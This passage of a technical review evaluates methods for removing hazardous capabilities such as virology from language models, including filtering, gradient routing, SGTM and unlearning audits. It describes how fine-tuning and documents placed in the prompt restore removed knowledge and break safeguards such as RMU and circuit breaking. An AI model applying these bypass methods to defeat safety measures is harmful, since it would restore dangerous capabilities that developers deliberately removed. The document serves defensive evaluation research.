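The earlier example of a random bit r and r XOR b shows how far off the bound can be. Suppose that these two bits are the activations and that the restricted bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, cannot get its loss below the 1 bit it would get by random guessing, so the bound is 0. Yet the two activations together determine b completely, and a network with one hidden layer could learn to compute b from them.

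A successful decoder doesn't prove that restricted data leaked, either. Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary encoder on only the digits 5 to 9, so no data on 0 to 4 had leaked into it. A decoder could still rebuild 0 to 4 from its encoding with an error of 0.08, presumably because the strokes and loops that make up some digits are enough to describe the others. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the encoding's numbers small, the error on the unseen digits rose to 0.27.

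The clean separation in the main experiment therefore depended heavily on a similar penalty. In a version with no penalty and a separate main decoder for each group of digits, the certificate had an error of only 0.09 when rebuilding the digits it was supposed to miss. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that separating digits in this way is "unnatural" and needs heavy regularisation. A certificate should be compared with one trained on a reference encoder with the same penalty, just as a loss should be compared with the reference model's loss.

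### An audit in bits

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, January 2026) presents a more elaborate decoder test for whether a language model's activations still reveal which texts it was supposed to forget. Y is 1 if a text belongs to the forgotten set and 0 otherwise. B is the original model's activations on that text, and U is the same model's activations after unlearning.

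Partial information decomposition splits what B and U together reveal about Y into four parts: what only B reveals, what only U reveals, what each reveals by itself, and what only the combination reveals. The parts satisfy

I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared
I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

Goel and colleagues define unlearned knowledge as the part unique to B, which the original model had and the new one lacks. Residual knowledge is the part both models share. To estimate it, they train two linear classifiers to predict Y, one from each model's final layer, and push them towards the same predictions. The shared information is at least H(Y) minus the classifiers' average loss, so the estimate is a lower bound, like the one for a single decoder.

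The audit covered five unlearning methods and Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The texts came from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. The table gives the Llama results in bits, with a last column added for this report.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on forgotten texts) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference (also trains on the texts to keep) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
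| NPO (trains against the forgotten answers) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU (corrupts internal activations) | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining without the texts | – | 0.002 | – |

The retrained model's score is reassuring, since a good audit should find almost nothing there. By the first equation, each sum should equal I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so the sums should be the same for every method. Instead they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and they also vary between methods for Gemma and Qwen. The ranking of the methods may be sound, but the sizes of the numbers should be interpreted with caution.

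The scores do partly predict how well an attack will work. Goel and colleagues tried to reverse the unlearning by fine-tuning on harmless examples. Across the three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the attack's success, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. But a low score doesn't guarantee that the unlearning will withstand fine-tuning. RMU had the least residual knowledge of the five methods, yet fine-tuning quickly reversed its effect in Shilov and colleagues' much smaller Wikipedia model.

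To use the audit on a confined network, a developer would have to compare virology papers used in training with similar ones held back. Comparing virology papers with recipes would not be useful, because the topic is visible in the text and a classifier could tell them apart using any model's activations. If a classifier can distinguish the trained-on papers from the held-back ones better with the core's activations than with the reference model's, the core depends on the restricted data, so noninterference fails.

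Passing the audit would be little evidence that the core lacks the capability, because a core could learn what all virology papers have in common without retaining any sign of which ones it saw. The audit would also miss the dormant virus detector described earlier, because a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 never affects the final layer. Goel and colleagues note that they tested only for membership in the forgotten set, in models that had learned the texts by fine-tuning, and that the audit gives no certified guarantee.

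### Fine-tuning as an attack

Fine-tuning can reactivate a dormant neuron, and an attacker with the weights would probably try it. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models until each one matched an ordinary model's biology loss. Each step updated all the parameters and used about 260,000 tokens of biology text. The table gives the full results.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
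|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weakly filtered (no biology) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strictly filtered (no biology or neighbouring subjects) | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

RMU clearly failed, since its model relearned the subject in a seventh of the time taken by a model that had never seen it. SGTM passed, but its model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, and a weaker model might learn everything more slowly.

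To account for this, we can compare SGTM with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general performance. In that comparison, SGTM resisted fine-tuning only about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss started higher but fell faster until the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM had removed some of its biology knowledge only superficially. If so, the loss after ablation overstated how much SGTM removed, and a little fine-tuning was enough to correct that estimate.

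The number of steps to full recovery doesn't show this early stage, which matters most for an attacker with little data. An attacker with 5 million tokens of biology text would run out after about 19 steps. Reporting the whole curve would be more informative, as would reporting excess description length, which adds up how much a model has to learn along the way.

Earlier results for gradient routing were less encouraging. When Cloud and colleagues retrained their models on 64 forest stories, filtering resisted the retraining best when all the labels were present. RMU started with the highest loss on those stories, but retraining removed most of that advantage. After the researchers adjusted for gradient routing's weaker general performance, it resisted retraining no better than RMU. Combining gradient routing with RMU worked better than using either alone.

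### What the attacker's own data teach

Every model improves when trained on the missing subject, so recovery alone is not evidence of a leak. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their children's story models for 75 steps on 128 passages from each deleted topic. The scores below are compute ratios, where 1 means the model matches an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Method | General stories | Deleted topics before | Deleted topics after |
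|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA (frozen base with adapters) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix (equal experts, no shared core) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models were never trained on the deleted topics, so their rise from 0.78 to 0.87 came entirely from the attacker's passages and what the models had already learned about stories in general. FT-LoRA's base model was never trained on those topics either, and its score rose by a similar amount. A developer who treated any recovery as leakage would have to reject both filtering and FT-LoRA, although these two methods keep restricted text out of the weights most reliably.

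The ablated model is best compared with the filtered one after the same attack. GRAM ended at 0.86 and filtering at 0.87, a difference well within the variation between runs, so there was no sign that GRAM's core helped the attacker more than the filtered model did. MaxEnt ended at 0.98, or 0.11 above filtering. The attacker used the same passages on both models, so the extra recovery must have come from knowledge still in the MaxEnt model.

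DEMix had by far the lowest score after fine-tuning, but only because it was bad at all kinds of stories. It would have ranked first if only the deleted topics had been tested.

For the models trained on virology and other real subjects, Roland and colleagues gave the attacker 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each deleted subject. That is about half a million tokens, as much text as Shilov and colleagues used in two steps. The attacker could train on the passages up to 200 times, at a quarter of the original peak learning rate, and keep the version with the best loss on held-out text. In the 800-million-parameter test, GRAM and FT-LoRA again stayed close to filtering after the attack. MaxEnt had looked good before the attack, which reversed most of its improvement.

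Keeping the best version sensibly prevents an attack from looking weak merely because it ran too long. But the tests used one attack recipe on every model, whereas the criterion for confining a capability requires the best attack on each. A developer could search over several recipes for each model, then add attacks that use more data. Passing a test with one small budget doesn't show that a model would withstand these other attacks.

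### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. At each size they kept virology and deleted cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. GRAM and FT-LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models kept their general performance but scored lower on the deleted subjects, so removal worked better as the models grew.

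Roland and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly general patterns of language, which any text can teach, so a small model loses little when its training data omits a subject. A larger model learns more that is specific to a subject such as nuclear physics, which it cannot learn from general text. If this is right, experiments on small models understate how much filtering and confinement can remove.

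The scores after fine-tuning also fell with model size, and came closer to the scores before fine-tuning. The attacker's fixed budget accounts for at least some of this apparent growth in resistance. The smallest model trained on about 2.4 million tokens of each restricted subject, and the attacker's half a million tokens were 22% of that. The largest model trained on about 250 million tokens of each, so the attacker's share was 0.2%, about 100 times smaller.

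A fixed budget is reasonable for estimating what someone with 500 passages could do. It does not show whether capabilities are harder to restore in larger models when the attacker's resources also grow. Testing that would require a budget that grows with the training data. The comparison with filtering is more reliable because the filtered models were tested with the same budget at each size, but the results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

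### Deep Ignorance

The most demanding fine-tuning tests so far are on filtered models rather than ablated ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might teach knowledge useful for biological weapons. For the main stage of training, they discarded any document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the total.

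The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, about 1,200 four-choice questions on knowledge that could be a step toward a biological threat. These questions test knowledge more directly than loss does. The unfiltered model answered about half of them correctly. A companion article, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the best filters lowered the score almost to chance, with little effect on unrelated knowledge.

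O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers about such threats. The papers came from the same collection as the exam questions, which favoured the attacker. The models' scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. A small amount of the same fine-tuning removed its protection.

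EleutherAI calls this tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. It hopes filtering will stop attackers who have little such data. For confinement, the result mainly shows that a filtered model can be a worthwhile standard to meet. It doesn't show whether an ablated GRAM or SGTM core of the same size would resist tampering for as long.

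Another of their attacks, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text with no papers about biological threats, would be especially useful for testing a confined network. It still broke the safeguards added after training, while the filtered models gained nothing on WMDP-Bio. Harmless text can teach little about biological threats, so a large gain must come mostly from knowledge the model already had. The test therefore separates leakage from relearning without depending so heavily on a reference model. A developer should also check how much the model's general performance improves, because an ablated core might gain a little just from fine-tuning repairing the damage from ablation.

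### Information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to change the weights if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write questions from the abstracts of papers about biological threats. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored almost at chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because their general reading ability let them use information they had never learned.

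A confined core would probably do the same, as Shilov and colleagues expect of SGTM, and noninterference allows it. A model that passes every test of stored knowledge could therefore still be useful to someone with a search engine.

Circuit breaking gave better protection here because it disrupts the processing of harmful text wherever the text comes from. But fine-tuning can remove it, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

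EleutherAI points out that this weakness could be useful for a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider could release a filtered model to everybody and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive papers. That would give a biosecurity laboratory some of what a virology module offers, without any restricted training. The unfiltered model still scored a little higher when both models had the abstracts, so knowledge in the weights seems to help even when a model can read relevant text.

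### Tests still to do

The published tests of SGTM and GRAM rely on loss, and the largest-scale tests use different subjects and attackers from the Wikipedia tests. Shilov and colleagues found a similar trade-off between removal and general performance when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology. But nobody has yet shown that an ablated model does as badly as its reference model on a realistic virology task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

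The models in these tests also had not gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The effect of those stages on the separation is unknown, so a developer would have to repeat the tests after them, on the version that people will receive. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in production or beyond 5 billion parameters, and the SGTM experiments used simple transformers rather than the mixture-of-experts designs common in larger systems.

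Combining the existing tests in one experiment would answer much of this. A developer could train a GRAM model and a filtered model at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, give both the same instruction tuning, and compare them on WMDP-Bio and on practical tasks. Attackers would fine-tune each model separately on harmless text, on half a million tokens of virology, and on 300 million tokens of virology, then test each version with and without papers in the prompt. If the GRAM core did noticeably better than the filtered model under any of these attacks, that would refute the claim that GRAM confines the capability as well as filtering does.
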